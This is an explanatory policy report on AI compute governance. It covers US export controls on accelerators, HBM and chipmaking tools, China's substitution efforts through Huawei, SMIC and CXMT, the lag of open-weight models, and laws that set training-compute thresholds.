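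Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

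Both sides have an interest in their account, and there isn't yet enough public evidence to decide between them. A useful test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind when American companies block suspicious accounts or delay releasing their best models. They should if distillation is the main cause of their progress, but the effect should be small if Chinese developers mostly rely on their own research.

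Distillation can't replace chips for the world as a whole, because somebody has to train the stronger model first. But it can make followers much less dependent on chips, as long as the leader keeps using compute to train stronger models and selling access to them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures how fast capabilities spread. In late 2023, Meta's open Llama 2 had a combined score of 39.9 in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had 75.7. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 was within about a point and a half of GPT-4o.

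Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent figure, from 16 October 2026. It reports that the best open model at hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. A week later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a closed model from June in the AI Security Institute's tests, so the lag in hacking may already be shorter.

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from May 2026, is that open models had been four months behind in general ability on average since January, slightly more than in October 2025. This gap in ability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

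Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the model then does better on it than on unfamiliar work. Closed companies can also delay releasing their best models, which makes the true gap larger than the measured one.

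The lag can be compared with the earlier example. Suppose all developers increase their compute fivefold a year and benefit equally from a threefold annual improvement in algorithms. What they can achieve then grows as if compute were rising 15-fold a year. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 15} \approx 1.7\ \text{years}$$

behind, or about 20 months. A four-month lag would correspond to a compute gap of only 2.5-fold, and a seven-month lag to about fivefold. If the makers of open models actually have much less compute than that, they must be getting extra help, for instance from distillation or unusually good methods. The comparison can't tell which, and it would give different answers if algorithms improved faster than threefold a year.

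The lag already matters for security. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

People who download an open model avoid the cost of training it, but they still need chips to run it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. Such a card is enough for one user, but a company that wants to serve millions of customers, or a government that wants thousands of AI researchers working at once, still needs large numbers of accelerators.

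## How far has China replaced the chips, memory and tools it was denied?

Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models, but they can't freely buy the accelerators used to train and run them. The United States, with some help from its allies, has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines used to make them since October 2022, and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024. The policy is based on the judgement that China can't replace these products for many years, and no other judgement about chokepoints has been tested on such a large scale.

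After four years, China has its own accelerators, its own process for making fairly advanced logic dies, and samples of its own HBM, but far less of each than it wants. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

### What did the United States restrict, and when?

Huawei's troubles began before the rest of China's. The American government put the company on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in late 2020 it lost access to TSMC, which had counted it among its largest customers. The later rules applied to the whole country:

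| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, chipmaking tools and software for designing advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that cover more chips |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and on 140 more companies |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 accelerator |
| July 2025 | End of the restriction on the H20 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Permission to sell the H200 accelerator to approved customers, case by case |

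Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the US export limits then in force. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025. That came to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. When Washington lifted its restriction on the H20, Beijing restricted imports of the chip.

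The H200 matters more, because it computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. That is also more than three times Huawei's expected output in 2026, measured in H100-equivalents. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the controls as looser on paper but was unsure how many more chips would legally reach China.

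The rules on chipmaking tools have changed less. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* dates their last substantive update to December 2024. In 2025 the American government restricted a much wider range of chip design software, but it withdrew the restrictions within two months as part of a trade deal tied to rare earths.

### How close are Huawei's accelerators to Nvidia's?

Huawei trails both in how many chips it makes and in what each one can do. These are Epoch AI's median estimates:

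| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Accelerators in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator in 2026 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Nvidia makes about four times as many accelerators as Huawei, and each does nearly seven times as much arithmetic, so the total computing power Nvidia produces is about 26 times larger. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges that most favour Huawei, it produces 6 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

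How quickly a model generates an answer often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and it plans one with 8,192. Such large systems work well only if the software can arrange for most communication to happen between nearby chips.

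Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI had forecast that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips and would train on Chinese chips when they couldn't get Western ones. That looks right so far. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some.

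The gap also shows in data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of a large Ascend site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Forecasts of Huawei's progress have varied widely. Huawei's output in 2026 doesn't support the claim one of its executives made in August 2025, reported by Geopolitechs, that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. McGuire (2025), testifying to Congress in favour of the controls, said the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best. Nvidia's B300 is now almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects a 17.5-fold lead in 2027.

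CFR said it was "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap, and claimed that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. The general forecast has held up, but the hundredfold figure is hard to believe. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

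### SMIC's progress without EUV

The October 2022 controls were meant to limit China's ability to make the most advanced chips. Less than a year later, Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (2023) that the controls were clearly failing.

SMIC has since improved its seven-nanometre technology but hasn't moved far beyond it. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified a newer version, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut the chip open for *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* and measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6, a comparable process that uses EUV, has 108 million.

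SMIC reached this density by adding steps. A DUV machine can't print the chip's finest wires close enough together in one exposure, so the factory prints widely spaced lines, coats the sides of each one, and removes the original lines, leaving twice as many lines made of the coating. Repeating this gives four times as many. TSMC needs only one round for the same layer of N6. Every extra step costs money and adds another chance to misalign the pattern.

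TSMC has also advanced since N6, which is now several generations old. Its process for Nvidia's next accelerators fits twice as many transistors per square millimetre as N+3. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer calculation than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, although Apple's better design accounts for part of the difference. Ahmad, who had helped write the 2023 verdict, and Wagner concluded that China was still advancing but not closing the gap.

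The share of SMIC's chips that work is much less certain. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a forum repost of an industry report, puts the expected yield of a five-nanometre process at about 30 per cent and its prices at 50 per cent above TSMC's. Wccftech discusses a rumour that the yield is 60 to 70 per cent, which another source dismissed as made up. None of these figures comes from SMIC.

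Huawei's designs are better evidence. Its 2025 flagship accelerator, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two of about 400. With the defect rate that SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC's seven-nanometre process, 0.14 per square centimetre, the yield formula gives

$$e^{-6.65 \times 0.14} \approx 39\%, \qquad e^{-4 \times 0.14} \approx 57\%$$

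so the smaller dies waste much less silicon. But each accelerator then has less silicon for arithmetic. By Epoch AI's measure, a 950 is worth about half an H100, while the 2026 total adds up only if a 910C is worth about 0.8. Huawei's newest chip is therefore weaker in this respect than the one it replaces, probably because Huawei had to design it around what SMIC could make.

Estimates of SMIC's volume also differ. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected it to have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, put the whole country's output below 20,000 a month in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The difference may be between capacity and output, since a new factory's capacity can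 be much higher than its output.

Either figure might be enough for Huawei if it got most of the wafers. SemiAnalysis calculated that its baseline forecast for Ascend chips would require at most 20,000 wafers a month. But Huawei has to share the wafers with other chip designers, and KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that central and local governments help decide how many each company gets. The government has also directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another manufacturer, Hua Hong, so a control that named only SMIC would miss some of the capacity.

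### Memory is the tightest limit

SemiAnalysis expected HBM to hold Huawei back long before logic dies did. In 2025 it forecast that if smuggling stopped, production would fall below its 2024 level once the company had used up its foreign memory. Instead, Huawei will probably make almost twice as many accelerators in 2026 as in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of where their memory comes from helps explain why:

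| Accelerators in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling |
| 240,000 Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the accelerators don't use HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the user's text. The chip can process many tokens at once at this stage, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. To generate the answer, a chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly, so Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT. The forecast was right about the HBM shortage but underestimated how many accelerators Huawei could make with the HBM it had.

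Only 16 per cent of the accelerators in the table use Chinese HBM, and even that figure may be too high. At the end of October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, within two months. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes the quantities so far as small. On 25 November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

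Downing also reported that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Outsiders can't tell from the Huawei name alone whether a Chinese factory makes the memory or it is repackaged foreign stock. If it is made in China, the shortage could ease sooner than outsiders expect, but if it is repackaged, it will run out when the supply of foreign memory does.

CXMT's low yield is another obstacle. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E chips are usable, compared with about 70 per cent at the market leader, SK Hynix, so CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each good one. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, and it will probably cost more than its foreign equivalents. Buyers may have little choice, since HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. In September 2026, Huawei and three other Chinese companies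 raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose, partly because of the worldwide shortage.

Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. Epoch AI modelled what would follow if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. It divided Nvidia's lead into two factors, the amount of usable HBM and the computing capacity that each company adds per gigabyte of HBM:

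| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | Nvidia's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73-fold | 2.7-fold | about 200-fold |
| 2028 | 11-fold | 9-fold | about 100-fold |

Much more Chinese memory would thus only halve Nvidia's lead, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. By 2028, Huawei's weaker chips would hold the company back almost as much as the memory shortage. This model assumes CXMT increases its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, which looks ambitious for a company only now starting limited production.

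In a more optimistic scenario, China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

### Which machines can China make?

China's progress in chipmaking tools is very uneven. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition technology to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. The Chinese machines might process fewer wafers per hour, and Chinese toolmakers couldn't quickly replace all the foreign machines. American officials accepted in 2015 that a Chinese etcher matched export-controlled American ones for the chips of that time, so this strength predates the 2022 controls.

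Lithography is much further behind. China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, and its own light sources are still prototypes. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030, which would keep SMIC at roughly the five-nanometre level until then. ChinaTalk thinks China's advanced chipmaking could stop for some years if it lost the use of its existing ASML machines.

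The July 2026 report that a state-owned company was mass-producing immersion DUV machines does not necessarily refute the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2032 to 2038. That forecast was for seven-nanometre chips, and an immersion machine can still be too imprecise to make them. Nobody has published the yield of a factory that relies on the new machines.

Huawei is also trying to get around lithography with a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another. Two layers can hold twice as many transistors in the same area without finer printing. Huawei reports that its first partly folded phone chip is 54 per cent denser. The company plans its first folded accelerator for 2030 and aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

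Stacking shifts Huawei's dependence to machines that are mostly free of export controls, such as EV Group's wafer bonders. Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond individual dies, got 45 per cent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27 per cent in the first half of the year. But a defect in either layer wastes both, and large accelerators are harder to cool than phone chips. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked logic in 2028, two years before Huawei, and with denser layers.

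### What counts as Chinese production?

Chips sold under Huawei's name can contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of seven-nanometre wafers from TSMC despite the controls. Chinese companies also bought roughly 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of that year, before new restrictions took effect in January 2025. Huawei's output in 2025 is therefore better evidence of how well it had prepared for the controls than of how well China could manage without foreign parts.

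Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei's production grows in 2027 and teardowns find only Chinese HBM, China will have replaced at least part of the foreign supply. If production falls, much of the apparent progress came from the stockpile.

Tool imports are also ambiguous evidence of how far China has replaced foreign machines. China imported $10.7 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in 2016, according to Tech and Business' *Senate Bill Would Ban US Exports of DUV Chipmaking Equipment to China*, and a record $51.1 billion in 2025, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). This growth of about 19 per cent a year suggests that China still needs foreign machines. But Silverado links the imports mainly to factories for older kinds of chips, and some buyers may have stocked up before the rules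 got stricter. China could also have been buying more domestic tools while its imports grew.

The American share of these imports fell from 23 to 9 per cent, but the value of imports from the United States rose from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that the three largest American toolmakers had $19 billion of revenue in China in 2025, although direct shipments from the United States fell by 34 per cent. Their revenue is far higher than the customs figure for imports from the United States, which excludes servicing and machines shipped from the companies' factories in other countries, such as Singapore.

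CEIC, an economic data company, found that the Netherlands more than doubled its share of China's chipmaking tool imports after 2023. TrendForce reports that ASML, the Dutch toolmaker, got about 33 per cent of its revenue from China in 2025 and expects about 20 per cent in 2026. The expected fall could mean that Chinese factories need fewer foreign machines, that they stocked up earlier, or that ASML's sales elsewhere are growing faster.

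ASML and Tokyo Electron also continue to service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which American toolmakers may not do. SMIC's results therefore show what it can achieve with foreign machines and foreign maintenance. (The MATCH Act would restrict this servicing.)

Smuggled chips make it harder still to judge what China's own industry has contributed. There are three public estimates of their number:

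| Source | Period | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates look fairly consistent, but the second builds on the first, and Epoch AI also used part of it, so they would share any error in the 2024 figure. Epoch AI's central estimate is about a third of the AI computing capacity in China, and its upper estimate is more than half. None of these figures include the foreign computers that Chinese developers can, in many cases, legally rent. A strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that Chinese chips are good.

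### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

ASML and other companies that sell to China argue that export controls encourage it to build what it can no longer buy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, has published arguments for and against this view. The CSIS paper *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access to the best technology in the short term but are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified and urgent effort to replace it. It cites huge public investment, rules that require government buyers to choose Chinese products, and a growing market share for Chinese toolmakers.

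Export controls could plausibly help Chinese toolmakers improve. A chipmaker that can buy the best machine in the world has little reason to test an inferior Chinese one, so the Chinese toolmaker never learns how its machine performs in a busy factory. When controls block the foreign machine, the chipmaker has to put up with the Chinese machine's early faults and help fix them. Even where foreign tools are still available, the risk of losing them next year is a reason to try a local supplier now.

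Supporters of the controls reply that China would have tried to replace foreign chips and tools anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that reducing dependence on them was official policy before April 2018, when the United States restricted sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. A September 2015 plan aimed to replace imports with Chinese products in key industries by 2025. Supporters can also argue from lithography that being cut off is not enough to produce a substitute. China has been unable to buy EUV machines for years, but it still has no substitute for them, and lithography is where it is furthest behind.

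Neither reply is conclusive. A government can set a target that its companies largely ignore, and the record imports of 2025 suggest that many Chinese chipmakers still preferred foreign tools ten years after the plan. Lithography may lag simply because its machines are the hardest to build, and the controls could have sped up work that will still take another decade. ASML has a commercial interest in its argument, though the argument may still be right.

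Both sides could be partly right. Controls might reduce the number of accelerators China has this decade but also lead it to stop needing foreign ones sooner. Whether that tradeoff favors the United States depends on how much the next few years of AI matter compared with the 2030s.

Researchers could test whether export controls sped up substitution by comparing tools that are about equally hard to make but face different controls. If the controls did speed it up, Chinese suppliers should have gained market share faster in the controlled tools after 2022, but not before. So far the opposite seems true, since China has gained most in simpler machines, such as those that polish wafers or strip photoresist, and very little in lithography. But governments chose to control the hardest tools, so this pattern may reflect difficulty more than the controls. Wafer bonders would make a better comparison,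 since they are hard to build and mostly uncontrolled. If Chinese bonders gain customers as fast as Chinese deposition tools, it would be hard to attribute the deposition tools' gains to the controls.

As with photoresist, repeat orders would be better evidence than revenue. Chinese toolmakers' revenue would have risen anyway as the country built more factories, so researchers need to know whether factories that could still buy the foreign machine chose the Chinese one and later reordered it.

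Relaxing a control is another way to test whether China's substitution depends on the controls. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, the Chinese government kept the chip out, which fits the view that self-sufficiency is a policy in its own right. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. H200 sales could repeat the test with a much better chip. If Chinese companies are free to buy it and keep ordering Ascends for the same work, the substitution will probably outlast the controls. If they go back to Nvidia, the substitution depended on the controls. If Beijing forbids the purchase, researchers would still not know whether it would have done so had China never been cut off.

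## At which point in the supply chain should a government act?

American controls on China cover accelerators, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines, with different results. Smugglers got around some of the accelerator controls. The memory controls began to hurt only as Chinese stockpiles shrank, and the lack of EUV machines has kept Chinese chipmakers generations behind TSMC. A government could also control data centres, electricity or data. The best choice depends on whether it wants to hold back a rival, supervise developers or protect its own supply.

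### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits regulation because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and the product of a concentrated supply chain.

Large amounts of compute are *detectable* because they need big buildings and a lot of power. In 2023 Amazon announced a system of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts even without cooling. Satellite images usually show data centres of that size. Small projects are much harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of technical methods, reports that the open language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is no more than a large office building might use. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its computers are doing.

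Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is *quantifiable* because officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Talent has no comparable measure. A scientist's citation count, for instance, is a poor measure of how useful that scientist would be to an AI company.

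The supply chain is concentrated, so a rule has to bind only a few firms. It can also leave most computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The four largest AI chip designers took about 10 per cent of advanced logic dies in 2025, so the share of advanced chips has probably grown a lot since 2022, though the two figures may not cover the same chips.

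The researchers rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate both data and algorithms "low" for detectability, and give neither a "high" on any property. These ratings are judgements, and they treat compute as a single category, but EUV machines, memory stacks and rented cloud time differ a good deal in how easily a government can find them or deny someone access to them.

Governments can use compute in three ways:

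- *Visibility* means knowing who is building what. A government might require cloud companies to report customers who rent enough chips for a very large training run.
- *Allocation* means changing who gets compute. Export controls take it away from rivals, while subsidies can give more of it to universities or to projects that defend against attacks.
- *Enforcement* means making people follow rules. A cloud company could refuse to serve a developer who had skipped a required safety audit.

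Some of these methods are ready to use and others are still ideas. Ansari classifies 20 of them and considers governments able to use the billing records that cloud companies already have. Counters inside each chip that would measure its work and stop it at a licensed limit don't yet exist in a secure form. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that.

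### Six possible control points

The table compares six places where a government could act. The entries for chips, memory and tools are based mainly on what has happened in China.

| Control point | Can the target replace it? | Speed of effect | Who has jurisdiction? | Ease of checking | Harm to other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Not for many years for EUV; sooner for simpler tools | Years, or less if repairs stop too | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Good for large machines, poor for spare parts | High if the rule covers tools for ordinary chips |
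| Accelerators | Partly, with weaker chips | Months for new supply; none on chips already sold | United States, Taiwan | Poor after the first sale | Moderate: science and business use the same chips |
| HBM | With difficulty, at low yield | Months to years, depending on stockpiles | South Korea, United States | Poor for loose stacks | Low: most of it goes into AI chips |
| Data centres and cloud | Often, by changing provider or buying chips | Immediate | The host country and the provider's home country | Good for size, weaker for purpose | Moderate: loss of privacy |
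| Electricity | Often, with on-site generation | Immediate for existing sites, years for new ones | National and local authorities | Good for the total, poor for its use | High if the limit is broad |
| Data | Easily for general text, hardly for some specialised data | None once copies have spread | Every country with a copy | Poor | High for general text, low for specialised data |

None of the six options is good in every column. The inputs that are hardest to replace are mostly far upstream, so cutting them off takes years to affect AI developers. A cloud company can lock out a customer within minutes, but the customer may have another provider by the following week.

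HBM is in some ways a good input to restrict when a government wants to deny compute to a rival, because three companies in two allied countries make almost all of it and few people outside AI would be affected. Yet the American controls were slow to have an effect because Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM. Restrictions are poorly suited to inputs that are small and can be stored for a long time if the government announces the rule, or lets people guess it, long in advance.

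Even when electricity is the bottleneck, a government can't easily use it to hold back a rival country, because the rival generates its own. At home, electricity gives a government some influence over what gets built, because most developers need permission to connect to the grid. It is less useful for finding out what a site does, because electricity meters can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power-based detection would raise false alarms.

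Jurisdiction can rule out an otherwise good point in the supply chain. The United States has authority over Nvidia but needs Dutch cooperation to stop all of ASML's sales and repairs. Most countries have no important suppliers, so they can't deny anybody an input, but they can still regulate data centres on their territory and companies that sell AI there.

### Deny the chips or the machines?

Both chip bans and tool bans reduce a rival's compute, but over different periods. A country's stock of chips changes each year according to

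$$\text{stock next year} = \text{stock this year} + \text{imports} + \text{home production}$$

if no chips wear out. Suppose a country owns 1 million accelerators and imports 500,000 a year. It also makes 200,000 in the first year, and each year it buys enough foreign machines to make 200,000 more than the year before. A chip ban stops the imports. A tool ban leaves home production at 200,000 a year. The table shows the stock in thousands:

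| End of year | No controls | Chip ban | Tool ban | Both bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,200 | 1,700 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 2,200 | 3,100 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 8,200 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 2,200 |
| 8 | 12,200 | 8,200 | 6,600 | 2,600 |

The tool ban has no effect in the first year. After six years the two bans have removed the same total number of chips, and from then on the tool ban's total is higher. If home production would have grown by only 100,000 chips a year, the tool ban would take 11 years to catch up. A government should therefore give priority to chips if it thinks the next three years matter most, and to tools if it is worried about the 2030s.

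The example leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and any extra effort the country makes once it is cut off. If the tool ban also covered spare parts and repairs, home production would eventually fall instead of staying level.

Neither ban affects the million chips that the country already owns. How much this matters depends on what the government fears. If it fears losing a race for the most capable models, the existing chips will soon matter little. If the world total tripled every year, a country that started with a tenth of the world's chips and got no more would have about 1 per cent after two years. But if the government fears a particular dangerous use, a million chips may be more than enough, and better algorithms will reduce the number needed.

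To control chips that are already installed, a government needs authority over the data centres that house them. An international agreement would also have to cover installed chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a tamper-resistant processor into AI chips to prove to other countries how their owners use them. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that countries would have to register powerful chips that lack this processor and watch for hidden stockpiles. That task grows with every year that chips are sold without the processor.

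### The Bucy report of 1976

Long before AI chips existed, American officials had to choose between restricting products and restricting the means of making them. In the early 1970s, the United States tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its allies by examining export licence applications one by one. It received more than 200 a day, about a tenth of them for communist countries. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) recommended a different approach. People usually call it the Bucy report, after Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who led the work.

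Its four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, including chips. They all concluded that knowing how to design and manufacture things mattered far more than finished goods. The report ranks 17 ways for technology to reach another country. The most effective is a turnkey factory, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run. Selling products without detailed manuals ranks near the bottom, because buyers who took the products apart could rarely work out how to make them.

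The task force wanted controls to concentrate on three kinds of export:

- detailed instructions for design and manufacturing, especially with teaching
- "keystone" equipment, meaning the special machine that completes a production line when all the others are general-purpose
- products that come with advanced know-how about operating or maintaining them

Most other products could then go through quickly. The task force put know-how first partly because a country that releases it cannot take it back. The task force also distrusted buyers' promises to use equipment only for civilian purposes, because a buyer could sign such a promise and still use the equipment to make military parts.

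EUV machines fit the idea of keystone equipment very well, and China's difficulty in replacing them supports the Bucy report's main argument. Accelerators are harder to classify because they are finished goods that AI developers use as production equipment. The task force wanted officials to judge a product by what it enables the user to do, and by that test accelerators could qualify for control. The report therefore gives little reason to exempt chips, though it supports controlling tools.

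The task force's recommendations warrant some caution because executives from Texas Instruments, General Electric and other exporters helped write them, and their companies would have gained from easier product sales. But they also sold licences and training, which the task force wanted to restrict.

Know-how is also the hardest thing on the list to control today, because people take it with them when they change jobs. One engineer who left ASML now leads a Chinese light-source team. Sastry and colleagues point out that civil liberties rightly limit how far a democracy can restrict such moves. The task force warned that controls would leak unless other countries enforced them, and it proposed denying further know-how to any ally that passed technology on.

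### Overseeing developers through training compute

A government that wants to make AI developers test their models or report accidents needs a way to find the developers whose models could do the most damage, but it doesn't need a chokepoint.

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating only how people use finished models would come too late for the worst risks, even though it would be simpler. One copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so nobody can track every copy once thieves have stolen the weights or the developer has published them. A model can also do harm inside the company that made it, before any customer has used it. Training is easier to notice because one training project takes far more compute than running a copy.

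Several laws and orders have therefore used the compute that went into training as a threshold:

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 1e26 operations; 1e23 for models trained on biological sequences | Report training and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
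| California SB 53 | 1e26 operations | Publish information about each new model, report serious incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 1e26 operations | Similar to California | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 1e26 operations | Similar, with yearly independent audits of large companies from 2028 | Starts in January 2027 |

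KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three state laws, which all define a large company as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as versions of a common model. The European Commission can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

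A threshold of 1e26 FLOP exempts small developers. Sastry and colleagues assumed in early 2024 that an H100 cost $5.60 an hour to rent and ran at 30 per cent of its peak speed. On those figures, a training run of that size would have cost about $520 million. A developer can also estimate the compute before training starts, but can't be sure of the model's abilities until someone tests it.

Critics complain that the thresholds become outdated. The European one dates from 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months. France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported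 revising it and letting developers argue that their model should be exempt. The European Commission can change the threshold on its own but had not promised to do so.

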